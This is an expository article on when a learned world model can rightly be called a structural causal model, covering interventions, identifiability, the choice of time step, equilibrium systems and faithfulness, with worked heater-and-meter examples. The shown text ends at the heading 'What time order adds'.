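# Structural causal models and learned world models: when a learned graph can be called causal

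## Background: world models, structural causal models and interventions

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Given the current state of a room or a road and a possible action, it returns the next state or a probability distribution over next states. Researchers train such models so that a robot or a software agent can compare the predicted results of different actions before acting. Many researchers also describe these models as structural causal models, or try to build them that way. A structural causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable. Calling a world model a structural causal model is a stronger claim than saying it predicts accurately, because a model can predict accurately with its arrows pointing the wrong way. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary,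 much of it from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### World models

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes that the meaning of "world model" is "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds the term applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. It covers both Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced as a real-time interactive simulator of worlds, and far smaller models that steer a single robot.

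Many models for choosing actions have two parts. An encoder turns the current observation, or the whole history of observations and actions, into a state s, typically a long list of numbers. A transition function, P(s' | s, a), gives the distribution of the next state s' when the state is s and the agent takes action a. Zhu warns against confusing s, which is the model's own summary, with the true state of the environment, because the two need not correspond one to one, especially when a single observation leaves much of the environment hidden.

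*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a typical learned world model, used to control a ball robot. A fixed, pretrained image encoder cuts each image into 256 patches and turns each patch into 1,280 numbers. A transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) takes those numbers, the robot's readings of its own body and an action, and predicts the numbers and readings one step later. Training compares the prediction with the encoding of the image that really came next, and no step of it sorts the 327,680 image numbers into causes and effects. To reach a goal shown in a picture, a search procedure proposes sequences of actions, and the model predicts where each would end. The robot executes the first action of the sequence whose predicted ending is closest to the encoded goal, then plans again.

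Other designers train the encoder and the predictor together from pixels, as in LeWM, which *CARE-WM* (2026) describes. Joint training can fail when the encoder turns every history into the same constant. The next state is then perfectly predictable, as Zhu points out, but it gives an agent no information. Designers have to add something to the training objective to prevent this.

### Structural causal models

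Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build a structural causal model, or SCM, from four parts: the variables V_1, ..., V_n that the model is about, noise variables U that stand for everything outside it, a probability distribution over the noise, and one function per variable,

V_i := f_i(pa_i, U_i).

Here pa_i stands for the parents of V_i, the other variables that its function uses. These are the direct causes of V_i. The causal graph has an arrow from every parent to its child. It usually has no loops, so one draw of the noise fixes the value of every variable.

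The sign := marks an equation as an assignment, in which the right-hand side determines the left. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease x and a symptom y with y = βx + u. Algebraically, this can be rewritten as x = (y − u)/β, which might suggest that the symptom influences the disease. Read as an assignment, the equation describes a process that produces the symptom from the disease and the noise u, and this process does not run in reverse. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew arrows beside his equations in the 1920s to show this direction. Pearl adds that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may have zero strength.

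An intervention, do(X = x), sets X to x from outside the system. In the model, it replaces X's equation with X := x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Leaving the others unchanged gives the model its causal content, because it requires each equation to describe a mechanism that would keep working if another were changed.

If the noise terms are independent of one another, there is a formula for the result. The joint distribution before the intervention is a product with one factor, P(v_i | pa_i), for each variable. To get the distribution after do(X = x), drop the factor for X and put X = x in the rest:

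P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i), with the product running over the variables outside X,

for every v that agrees with X = x, and zero for any other v. This is the truncated factorisation formula. Its right-hand side contains only ordinary conditional probabilities, which passive records can supply, so somebody who has the right graph can compute the results of experiments that nobody has run. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use the formula as a definition: a graph that factorises the joint distribution is causal if the formula gives the correct result for any intervention. On that definition an experiment can show that a graph is not causal.

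Independent noise is a strong assumption because it excludes unobserved confounders. A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables move together. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a population in which some patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Resistant patients usually develop hypertension, doctors mostly give a certain drug to patients with hypertension, and resistant patients survive on it. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone were forced to take the drug, and 40% would survive if it were withheld from everyone. Resistance is the confounder because it affects both who gets the drug and who survives.

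An analyst who knows the graph can still calculate the 25% from the records if they include hypertension, because resistance affects the prescription only through hypertension. The analyst calculates survival separately for treated patients with and without hypertension, then averages the two figures, weighting them by how common hypertension is. Without the graph, the analyst would have no reason to prefer this calculation to the naive one. Pearl insists that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, because confounding is itself a causal concept.

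A world model's transition function, when learned from recordings, gives P(s' | s, a), the distribution of next states after someone chose action a in state s. A planner needs P(s' | s, do(a)), the distribution when a is set by intervention. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives conditions under which the two are equal. Either the recorded actions were random, or nothing unmeasured influenced both the action and the outcome once the state is fixed. Every action must also have had some chance of occurring in every state, and choosing an action must have had the same result as setting it would have had. If these conditions fail, the learned function still predicts what follows when the recorded people or programs choose an action, but it may not predict what happens when a planner sets one.

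### A heater, a room and a meter

Let H be the setting of a heater, T the temperature of the room and M the reading of a meter on the wall, each measured from its usual level. The true mechanisms are

H := U_H
T := 2H + U_T
M := T + U_M

with independent Gaussian noise terms of mean 0 and variance 1. The graph is H → T → M. The variance of T is 4 + 1 = 5, that of M is 6, and the covariance of T and M is 5.

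Suppose the meter reads 3. The best estimate of the temperature is the reading times the covariance of T and M divided by the variance of M, which gives E[T | M = 3] = (5/6) × 3 = 2.5. The estimate is below 3 because part of a high reading is usually meter noise. Now suppose somebody moves the needle to 3. This replaces the equation for M with M := 3 and leaves the equations for H and T unchanged, so the average temperature is still E[T | do(M = 3)] = 0. The truncated factorisation gives the same answer, because dropping the factor P(m | t) leaves P(h)P(t | h), the joint distribution of H and T before the intervention.

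Next take a model with every arrow reversed, M → T → H:

M := V_M, with noise variance 6
T := (5/6)M + V_T, with noise variance 5/6
H := (2/5)T + V_H, with noise variance 1/5

Its variances and covariances all match the true ones. A Gaussian distribution has no other features in which the two models could differ, so they have the same joint distribution. No held-out test set of passively recorded data can distinguish them, however large, because they make the same predictions on all such data, but their predictions differ under intervention.

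| Quantity | True model, H → T → M | Reversed model, M → T → H |
|---|---|---|
| Average T when the meter happens to read 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average T when somebody sets the meter to 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average T when somebody sets the heater to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average M when somebody sets the temperature to 3 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that planned with the reversed model would try to warm the room by pushing the needle, and would leave the heater alone.

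The exact match depends on the Gaussian noise. With linear equations, independent non-Gaussian noise and no hidden confounders, passive data would reveal the direction. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites this result. But the problem also arises without Gaussian variables. Bareinboim and colleagues give a version with three on-off variables in a chain, where each variable passes its value to the next and noise sometimes flips it. The chain and its reversal again share one joint distribution. If each link flips the value one time in ten, switching the first variable on leaves the last one on 82% of the time in the forward chain and 50% of the time in the reversed one.

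### Three levels of question

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions about a system into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. "What temperature goes with a meter reading of 3?" is a question of association, and it can be answered from the joint distribution. "What will the temperature be if somebody sets the meter to 3?" is a question of intervention. A counterfactual question concerns one past case: if the heater was at 1, the room at 2.5 and the meter at 3, what would the meter have read had the heater been at 0?

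We use an SCM to compute the counterfactual in three steps. First, we infer the noise from what happened, which gives U_T = 0.5 and U_M = 0.5. Second, we replace the heater's equation with H := 0. Third, we run the other equations with the same noise, which gives a room temperature of 0.5 and a meter reading of 1. The interventional question has a different answer, 0, which is the average meter reading over all cases under do(H = 0).

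Even unlimited experiments would not confirm the counterfactual meter reading of 1. We could change the room's equation to T := 2H − U_T whenever H is zero or below, and keep T := 2H + U_T otherwise. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, every passive record and every experiment would have the same distribution as before, but the counterfactual room temperature would be −0.5 and the meter reading 0. Bareinboim and colleagues give a starker example, in which two models agree on all experiments with a treatment. For a patient who took the treatment and died, one model implies that the patient would certainly have died without it, and the other that the patient would certainly have lived.

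The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every SCM, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because for any SCM there is another with the same observational distribution and a different answer to some interventional question. A few exceptions exist between intervention and counterfactual, for instance when one variable copies another without noise.

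A world model's data arrive in time order, which rules out some reversed arrows because effects do not precede causes. But Ibeling and Icard prove that experiments generally cannot determine counterfactuals even when the time order of the variables is known. They also prove that no experiment could verify any assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from experiments.

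Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, because the theorem concerns data without assumptions. Given a correct graph and no hidden confounders, the truncated factorisation gives every interventional distribution from passive data, but whoever supplied the graph has to justify it.

### Identifiability

In Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and produce the same data distribution also agree on that quantity. Suppose an analyst has passive records of the heater, the room and the meter, and assumes linear equations and independent Gaussian noise. The average temperature under do(M = 3) is then not identifiable, because the two chains fit the records equally well but give 0 and 2.5. It becomes identifiable if the analyst also assumes that the meter does not affect the room's temperature, or obtains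 data from trials in which somebody moved the needle.

Whole models can seldom be identified exactly, but often this doesn't matter. Kori and Russo describe a robot that pushes a red block and a blue block about a table. Two models of the table might store the blocks in opposite slots and still lead to the same predictions and decisions. They therefore define a model as identifiable up to an equivalence if any two candidates that produce the same data distribution differ only in ways declared not to matter. Models that the available data cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. Swapped slots within a class are harmless, but causal graphs over known variables often allow arrows to be reversed within a class, which matters to anyone who plans to intervene. A proof of identifiability "up to equivalence" is therefore useful to the extent that all members of the class give the same answer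 to the question being asked.

### Why people want causal world models

The most direct reason to want a causal model is planning. An agent considering an action that nobody took in the training data needs to know what the action would do, and past associations may mislead it. A causal model also helps when the environment changes. If the room gets a heater twice as strong, the agent has to relearn only the temperature equation in the true model, which changes from 2H to 4H, but all three equations in the reversed model. Richens and Everitt prove, for a certain class of decision tasks, that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. A third reason is that people want to inspect the models they build. Kori and Russo note that the internal states of Dreamer, a well-known family of predictive world models, need not have any explicit causal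 or semantic meaning, whereas an SCM has named variables and separate mechanisms that an engineer can check one at a time. That benefit depends on the arrows being right, since the reversed model would give the engineer a readable but false account of how the room gets warm.

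## Stating the claim: how a learned world model is written as a structural causal model

The reversed heater model, in which the meter sets the temperature of the room, meets the definition of a structural causal model (SCM). So the claim that a world model "is an SCM" cannot by itself be tested against the environment. A testable claim has to name the variables, the time step, what counts as setting a variable, and which of the model's answers should hold in the environment.

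### From a transition function to equations

The first step is to choose the variables. For the robot with the red and blue blocks, Kori and Russo turn each image into a list of entities (the blocks, the gripper, the goal region) and give each one attributes such as position, velocity and contact. They then add variables for relations between pairs of entities, such as whether the red block is leaning on the blue one. They don't draw a causal graph over the pixels, which seems right because a pixel can show the block at one moment and the table at the next, and no single mechanism governs it.

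Every variable also needs a time. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) points out that an arrow between undated variables might relate them at all times, at any time or only at some particular times, which leaves it unclear why the graph should have no loops. With a thermostat, for example, the heater's state H affects the room's temperature T, and T switches the heater on or off, so the undated graph has a loop. Dating the variables removes the loop because the arrows then run from H(t) to T(t+1) and from T(t) to H(t+1).

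The next step is one equation per variable:

z_i(t+1) := f_i(pa_i(t), a(t), u_i(t+1)).

Here pa_i(t) stands for the state variables at time t that f_i uses, a(t) is the action and u_i is noise. Compared with a transition function P(s' | s, a), this form separates a fixed rule from the noise and splits the next state into parts that each have their own inputs. Some papers separate out the noise but don't split the state. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (Yu and Inamura, 2026) writes the whole next state as s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), u(t)), with another equation for what the sensors return. That is an SCM, but its graph doesn't show which parts of the state affect which others.

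Copying the equations for every time step unrolls the model into one long graph. If all the arrows run from one step to the next, the graph cannot have loops, and time order fixes the direction of every arrow.

The author must decide whether to allow arrows within a time step as well. If a robot's camera takes ten images a second and a push travels through a stack of blocks in a few milliseconds, the blocks' positions will change together between two images. The model then needs either an arrow between two variables in the same time step or correlated noise, and the direction of causation is ambiguous again. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) gives an example in which two series receive the same Gaussian shock at each step. In one model the shock enters X, which passes it to Y within the step, and in the other it enters Y, which passes it to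 X. The two models have the same joint distribution, and time order can't distinguish them because X and Y change in the same step.

### Is an action a variable or an intervention?

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) gives the action an equation, like any other variable. The equation's inputs are the history of observations and actions, plus noise, and its function is the behaviour policy. Running a different policy means replacing that equation, which is an intervention in a broad sense. Yu and Inamura instead define every action that an agent executes as do(a), which relies on an assumption that may be false for recorded data.

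To see what it assumes, let W stand for everything unmeasured that affects the next state. Then

P(s' | s, a) = Σ_w P(s' | s, a, w) P(w | s, a)

P(s' | s, do(a)) = Σ_w P(s' | s, a, w) P(w | s).

The formulas differ only in the last factor, because we may learn something about w from seeing that somebody chose a, but not from setting a ourselves.

Suppose a cold front arrives in half of all hours, whatever the room's temperature. The occupants read the forecast and turn the heater on in 90% of the hours with a front and 10% of the hours without one. The heater adds 2 degrees over the hour and a front takes away 3. The recordings include the temperature and the heater setting but not the weather. On average, the recorded temperature changes by 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 degrees when the heater is on and by −0.1 × 3 = −0.3 when it is off. A model that learned these averages perfectly would lead a cold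 occupant to leave the heater off. If the heater is set regardless of the forecast, the average change is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5 degrees with it on and −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 with it off.

The heater shows how each of Kori and Russo's conditions for equating the two can fail:

- Consistency (setting an action works like choosing it) fails if the occupants always shut the window when they turned the heater on and the planner only flips the switch.
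- Positivity (every action sometimes occurs in every state) fails if nobody ever ran the heater above 25 degrees, because the recordings then contain no cases from which to learn what it does there.
- The absence of unmeasured confounding given the state fails with the cold fronts, because the choice of action carries information about W even once s is fixed. Randomising the actions would have prevented this.

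When the recorded actions came from a program, we know what inputs it received, and conditioning on the whole history of those inputs removes the confounding. But a world model usually compresses the history into a state s, and if it discards something that influenced both the program's action and the outcome, the confounding returns. So whether the condition holds depends partly on the learned encoder.

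### Kori and Russo's causal world model

Kori and Russo define a causal world model as a tuple of five parts: a space of observations, a space of actions, a space of states made of entities and their relations, a probability distribution over all of these, and a utility function that scores actions and states. The distribution breaks down into a transition function, a model that infers the state from an observation, and a model that predicts the next observation from the next state.

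They then ask how far data can determine each component. Their answer is a table of what may differ between two models that count as equivalent, together with conditions for the components to fit together. In simplified form:

| Component | When two models count as equivalent or compatible |
|---|---|
| Latent state | One state vector is an invertible linear transformation of the other, plus a constant |
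| Entities | The same entities occupy different slots |
| Attributes of an entity | An invertible linear transformation, plus a constant, stays within the block of attributes |
| Relations between entities | The slots are reordered in the same way for both entities, and each number may be rescaled and shifted |
| Prediction of observations | Encoding and decoding approximately undo each other on the data |
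| Transition function with actions | Corresponding states and actions lead to corresponding next states with the same probabilities |
| Causal graph | The same pairs of variables are joined, and the same v-structures occur |
| Utility | Corresponding states and actions have the same utility |

In a v-structure, two variables with no arrow between them both have arrows into a third. The true heater chain and its reversal connect the same pairs of variables and have no v-structures, so they count as equivalent in the row for the causal graph. Kori and Russo note that this kind of equivalence need not preserve the effects of actions. Most of the other rows allow only relabelling and rescaling, which is harmless as long as the same relabelling applies throughout the model. If it does, and the components fit together, the best policy in one model corresponds to the best policy in the other.

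Despite its name, the definition does not include a causal graph among its five parts, and a purely predictive model with entities, actions and utilities would satisfy it. The causal content comes from the conditions on actions and from a further assumption that every relevant common cause is either in the observation or inferable from it. Most robots operate under partial observability and with hidden confounders, which Kori and Russo leave to later work, along with algorithms and tests.

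### Why the form alone is cheap

Buesing and colleagues prove that any partially observed decision process, the standard description of an agent with noisy and incomplete observations, can be written as an SCM. If the next state is a single number, the SCM draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the value below which a fraction U of the distribution P(s' | s, a) lies. The next state is then a fixed function of s, a and the noise U, and its probabilities are exactly the original ones. If the state has several numbers, the SCM draws them one after another, each given the ones already drawn. Any order reproduces the original probabilities, but different orders generally give different arrows within the time step.

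A language model can also be written as a structural causal model. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do this with two equations. The first describes the network, which turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The second describes the sampler, which picks a token using those probabilities and some noise. They can then replace a word in a finished answer, keep the same noise values and regenerate the text that follows. In their example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When they replace "blue" with "purple", the model goes on to mention lavender.

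This is a correct causal account of a program, but it doesn't show whether anything in the world makes lavender purple. Similarly, a program that draws a meter reading, then a temperature given the reading, then a heater setting given the temperature has the causal graph M → T → H. Changing the meter number halfway through a run also changes the temperature number. The graph is false only if someone reads its variables as the real meter, room and heater.

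The substantive claim is that each equation matches a mechanism in the world, so that setting a real variable has the same effect as setting its counterpart in the model. (The causal graph of a network's own computation is separate from the environment's.) *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) treats the model as a formal, machine-verifiable description of the conditions under which a system such as a self-driving car can operate safely. We can ask whoever specifies such a model to defend each arrow, but nobody chose the arrows of a learned model, so we need separate evidence that its equations match mechanisms in the world.

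### The graph depends on the time step

Take three variables in which x drives y and y drives z, and each also partly persists:

x(t+1) := 0.5x(t) + e_x
y(t+1) := 0.5x(t) + 0.5y(t) + e_y
z(t+1) := 0.5y(t) + 0.5z(t) + e_z

There is no arrow from x to z. Now suppose the data contain only every second step. Substituting the equations into themselves gives

z(t+2) = 0.25x(t) + 0.5y(t) + 0.25z(t) + noise.

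The graph now has a direct arrow from x to z, with coefficient 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which stands for the path through y at the skipped step. With every fourth step sampled, the arrow from x to z has a larger coefficient than the arrow from x to y (0.375 versus 0.25), even though no direct mechanism links x to z.

Skipping steps also creates confounding, because the noise that enters x at the skipped step affects both x and y at the next recorded step. If each noise term has variance 1, the combined noise terms of x and y have a covariance of 0.25, although the original noise terms were independent. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule for data that contain every u-th step. Each arrow corresponds to a path of length u in the true graph, and two variables become confounded if some variable reaches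 both of them by equally long paths of fewer than u steps.

Whether the new arrow is a mistake depends on how long the intervention lasts. If somebody sets y to 0 only at time t, x(t) still affects z(t+2) through y(t+1), and the coefficient of 0.25 is correct. If somebody holds y at 0 throughout, x has no effect on z, and the coarse model is wrong. Hyttinen and colleagues warn that this could lead an engineer to conclude that controlling a variable requires intervening on two others when one would be enough. Anyone claiming a direct cause therefore has to give the time step and say how long the intervention lasts.

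A finer time step helps, but many physical processes have no smallest time step. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Boeken and Mooij, 2026) defines causal graphs for noisy processes in continuous time and treats discrete-time models as projections of them. In one of its examples, a gene circuit, one protein influences another only through a third. The first two are independent given the third protein's whole history, but they may be dependent given only its values at a few moments. Sampling can also remove an arrow. If A disturbs B and B fully recovers by the next sample, the sampled graph has no arrow from A to B.

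### Graphs that change with the state

Pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, use this example to argue that one fixed graph is too crude for a world model. Their "meta-causal graph" is a collection of graphs with a rule that assigns each state to one of them. For the door, only the graph for unlocked states has an arrow from pushing to opening. Zhao, Li and colleagues assume that an algorithm which learns a single graph from pooled data will return every arrow that occurs in any of the graphs.

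An ordinary SCM can handle the door too, if the lock is a variable: the door opens if somebody pushes it and it is unlocked. The graph then has arrows from both the push and the lock, and it isn't wrong, since an arrow only allows for an influence. But a set of graphs makes a stronger claim, because it specifies the states in which the influence is absent. This matters to a planner deciding whether to look for a key. Where the state omits the lock, neither form works, and pushing simply looks unreliable. (Some algorithms learn such state-dependent graphs from data.)

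### Differential equations at equilibrium

Engineers and scientists often describe an environment with differential equations, then study only the states where it comes to rest. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) shows when an SCM can describe these resting states. An intervention here holds a variable constant for all time. At rest, every rate of change is zero, which gives one equation per variable. Each equation must stay labelled with its variable, because an intervention on a variable replaces that variable's equation, and an unlabelled list does not show which one to replace. Solving each equation for its own variable gives the SCM.

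Their example is a row of masses joined by springs, with friction, between two walls. If the springs are identical, the equation for each mass places it halfway between its neighbours. With two masses and walls at 0 and 3,

Q_1 := Q_2/2
Q_2 := (Q_1 + 3)/2,

which puts the masses at 1 and 2. Holding the first mass at 2 moves the second to 2.5, and holding the second at 1 moves the first to 0.5. Each mass is a cause of the other, so the graph has a loop, yet the model gives correct answers about both interventions. It contains nothing about how fast the masses settle, and systems with quite different dynamics can share it.

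The construction requires a stable system, one that settles at the same point from every starting state and still does so under the interventions needed to define each equation. The standard predator-prey model does not meet this requirement because its populations keep oscillating.

Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, show that an SCM can fail to describe even a basic enzyme reaction at equilibrium. An enzyme binds to a substance, turns it into a product and comes free again. The total of free and bound enzyme never changes, so the equilibrium concentrations depend on how much enzyme there was at the start. In an SCM for the four concentrations, the equation for each one must give the value it settles at when the other three are fixed. But these four equations leave out the starting amounts and have many solutions, so no SCM over these variables can determine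 which solution the reaction will reach. Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models instead, in which each constraint comes with the interventions under which it still holds. They concede that these models lack an intuitive graph. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) adds that researchers have repeatedly run into trouble using one graph to show both the independences and the causal effects of a system at equilibrium.

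Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, objects to fixing the arrows in such cases. The gas law PV = nRT has no direction, since compressing a gas at constant temperature changes its pressure, while heating it under a free piston changes its volume. Kalinin would store the law without arrows and require each intervention to specify both the variable being set and the variable that responds. Kalinin also argues that, in physical systems where influence takes time to travel, loops appear only because the modeler left out time.

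World models mostly avoid this difficulty because they take the previous state as an input, and that state can include the starting amount of enzyme. The difficulty returns if the time step is long compared with the time the system takes to settle, as when blocks always come to rest between two images. Arrows within the step then describe an equilibrium, and an author who draws them needs to argue that the equilibrium has an SCM.

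### Four claims of rising strength

Authors may mean different things when they call a world model causal. The weakest claim is that the model predicts well from recordings, which does not establish the effects of actions other than those recorded. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, calls questions about those effects counterfactual, but in Pearl's terms most of them are about interventions.

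Getting the actions right still leaves the rest of the graph open. Suppose an engineer set the heater at random, so that the conditions for reading its effects from the data hold. The true equations are T := 2H + U_T and M := T + U_M. Compare them with

M := 2H + V_M, with noise variance 2
T := H + 0.5M + V_T, with noise variance 0.5.

For every heater setting, this model gives exactly the true joint distribution of temperature and meter reading, so no experiment that only sets the heater could refute it. The model has one more arrow than the true graph, which might make us suspicious. If somebody sets the meter to 3, the model predicts an average temperature of 1.5, but the true average is 0.

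As in the heater example, counterfactuals also require an assumption about the noise. Suppose a robot's gentle push leaves a block in place with probability 0.5, moves it left with probability 0.25 and moves it right with probability 0.25. For a hard push, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, in the same order. The robot pushed gently and the block went left, and we want to know where a hard push would have sent it. We can generate the outcomes from a number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, giving each outcome an interval as long as its probability. If the intervals are in the order stay, left, right, then U was between 0.5 and 0.75, and a hard push would certainly have sent the block right. If the order is left, stay, right, then U was below 0.25, and the block would certainly have gone left again. Both orders give the same probabilities for each push. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation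 with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) demonstrates this problem for transition functions and proposes a noise mechanism under which an outcome changes only if some other outcome has become more probable relative to it.

Chatzi and colleagues use that mechanism for language models, as does *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). Chatzi and colleagues are justified in using it because they build the sampler themselves. For an environment, the same mechanism is an assumption, because nobody chooses how nature's noise works.

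The assumption is easiest to defend when the noise stands for a hidden fact. Buesing and colleagues tested counterfactual reasoning on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with each tile hidden 90% of the time. The only important unknown was the starting layout. They inferred it from a recorded game and estimated how another policy would have done on the same layout. Their estimates improved as they used more of the recording. But they gave the model the true rules of the game, so the experiment shows how correct mechanisms can be useful, but not whether a model can learn them.

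Each claim in the table adds commitments to those of the rows above it.

| Claim | What the model gets right | What it commits its author to |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive dependence | P(s' \| s, a) for actions chosen as in the training data | Accuracy on new recordings made under the same behaviour policy. An arrow means only that one variable helps to predict another. |
| Correct effects of the trained actions | P(s' \| s, do(a)) | Consistency, positivity, and either randomised actions or no unmeasured confounding given the state. The arrows between state variables may still be wrong. |
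| Correct effects of setting state variables | The distribution of later states after do(z_i = v), for each variable z_i in the claim | Variables that somebody could set separately, a stated time step and duration of the intervention, and equations that continue to hold when another one is replaced. |
| Correct counterfactuals | What would have happened in one recorded case under a different action or state | The right noise mechanism: which noise stays the same across the two cases, and how each equation uses it. Experiments alone generally cannot confirm this. |

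## What the data can settle when the variables are given

To predict the effects of setting state variables, a model needs the right arrows between them. Suppose the variables are already chosen and all of them are measured, so a learner only has to find the graph. The number of graphs consistent with the recorded data then depends on a few assumptions about how a graph relates to the data.

### Independence and Markov equivalence

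Under the Markov assumption, once we know a variable's direct causes, we learn nothing more about it from the variables it does not influence. In the heater chain H → T → M, the setting H helps to predict the meter reading M, but not once we know the temperature T. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) point out in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that the assumption holds automatically for any structural causal model with independent noise. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than coincidence.

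The chain implies only one independence, between H and M given T. The reversed chain and the fork H ← T → M imply the same one, so we cannot use it to tell the three graphs apart. If sunshine S also warms the room and we drop the meter, the graph becomes H → T ← S. Heater and sunshine are independent, but they become dependent once we know the temperature, because a hot room with the heater off suggests that the sun is out. T is a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two others. No other way of directing the links H–T and T–S gives this pattern, so passive data are enough to determine the direction of both arrows.

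Two graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independences, exactly when they have the same skeleton (the same pairs joined, ignoring direction) and the same v-structures. With both assumptions and no hidden confounders, unlimited passive data determine the equivalence class. To narrow the class further, a learner needs something else, such as non-Gaussian noise, which reveals direction in linear models.

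The PC algorithm, from 1991, finds the class in two phases (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*). It first links every pair of variables, then deletes a link whenever the pair is independent given some set of other variables. In the second phase, it looks for colliders and sets the arrow directions they imply.

The size of the equivalence class depends on the graph. A chain of 50 variables belongs to a class of 50 graphs, one for each variable that could be the starting point. When Kugler and colleagues ran FLOP, an algorithm that searches for the equivalence class, on such chains, it found the links but directed them at random. On random graphs with 50 variables, the classes were small, and FLOP outperformed an algorithm designed for the kind of non-Gaussian data they used.

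### When two effects cancel

Faithfulness can fail in an ordinary house. Let C be how cold it is outside, H the heater's output and T the room's temperature, each measured from its usual level. An outdoor sensor turns the heater up in cold weather:

C := U_C
H := C + U_H
T := −0.6C + 0.6H + U_T

with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each unit of cold lowers the temperature by 0.6 directly and raises it by 0.6 through the heater. Substituting the second equation into the third gives T = 0.6U_H + U_T, which doesn't contain C. In the recordings, the weather and the room's temperature are independent, although the graph has an arrow between them.

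A learner that assumes faithfulness leaves that arrow out. It also finds that C and T become dependent given H, which indicates a collider, so it returns C → H ← T. With H := C + 0.44T and noise of variance 0.74, this model matches the true joint distribution, up to rounding. But it implies that turning up the heater doesn't change the room's temperature, when each unit of output actually adds 0.6, and that a cold spell wouldn't change it either if the heater broke.

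The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the coefficients were drawn at random from a smooth distribution. This defence is weaker for engineered systems, where someone may have tuned a controller so that a disturbance has no visible effect. Near-cancellation is also a problem because the remaining correlation is hard to detect. With +0.58 in place of +0.6, the correlation between weather and temperature is about −0.017, and it takes about 13,000 independent recordings before that exceeds twice its standard error.

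Kugler and colleagues call faithfulness untestable and compare it with covariance-faithfulness, which concerns only correlations. In one of their examples, X_2 := X_1 + N_2 and X_3 := 2X_1 − X_2 + N_3, with non-Gaussian noise. X_2 and X_3 are uncorrelated but still dependent, so a learner that uses only correlations gets the wrong graph, while a full test of independence would detect the dependence. In another example, the correlations are informative and the independences are misleading. Neither assumption implies the other, and they see no principled reason for the field to prefer faithfulness by default.

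### How interventions shrink the class

Setting the heater at random would expose the cancellation, because the room would then be colder in cold weather. An intervention that sets a variable deletes the arrows into it. Two graphs stay equivalent under a set of interventions only if they have the same skeleton and v-structures both before and after each deletion.

Suppose somebody sets the temperature in the heater chain. If only the meter reading changes, the graph is H → T → M. If only the heater setting changes, the graph is the reversed chain, H ← T ← M. If both change, it is the fork, H ← T → M. One intervention on the middle variable is therefore enough to identify the graph. Setting the meter would be less useful because it changes nothing else in either the true chain or the fork, so it can't distinguish them.

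Zhao and colleagues state that the graph is identifiable if, for every arrow, some intervention sets exactly one of its two ends. With p variables, p − 1 single-variable interventions, each on a different variable, meet this condition for any graph. In the worst case, all p − 1 are necessary. If every pair of variables is joined and no intervention sets either of two variables that are adjacent in the causal order, reversing the arrow between them changes none of the results.

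Sparse graphs need fewer interventions. In the 50-variable chain, setting one variable shows which side of it the chain begins on, so an experimenter who halves the remaining stretch each time needs at most five.

These counts assume no hidden confounders, enough data from each experiment and the ability to set variables one at a time. An agent often can't set variables that way through its actions, and Zhao and colleagues note that some states are unreachable by any sequence of interventions. Softer interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting the connection, can also help. For example, doubling a heater's strength changes how the temperature responds to the setting. Chen and colleagues handle both kinds of intervention by pooling all the data and adding a variable that records which experiment each row came from. This variable has an arrow into whatever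 the experimenter changed, which can form a v-structure with a real cause of the same variable and so reveal the direction of that cause's arrow.

### What time order adds

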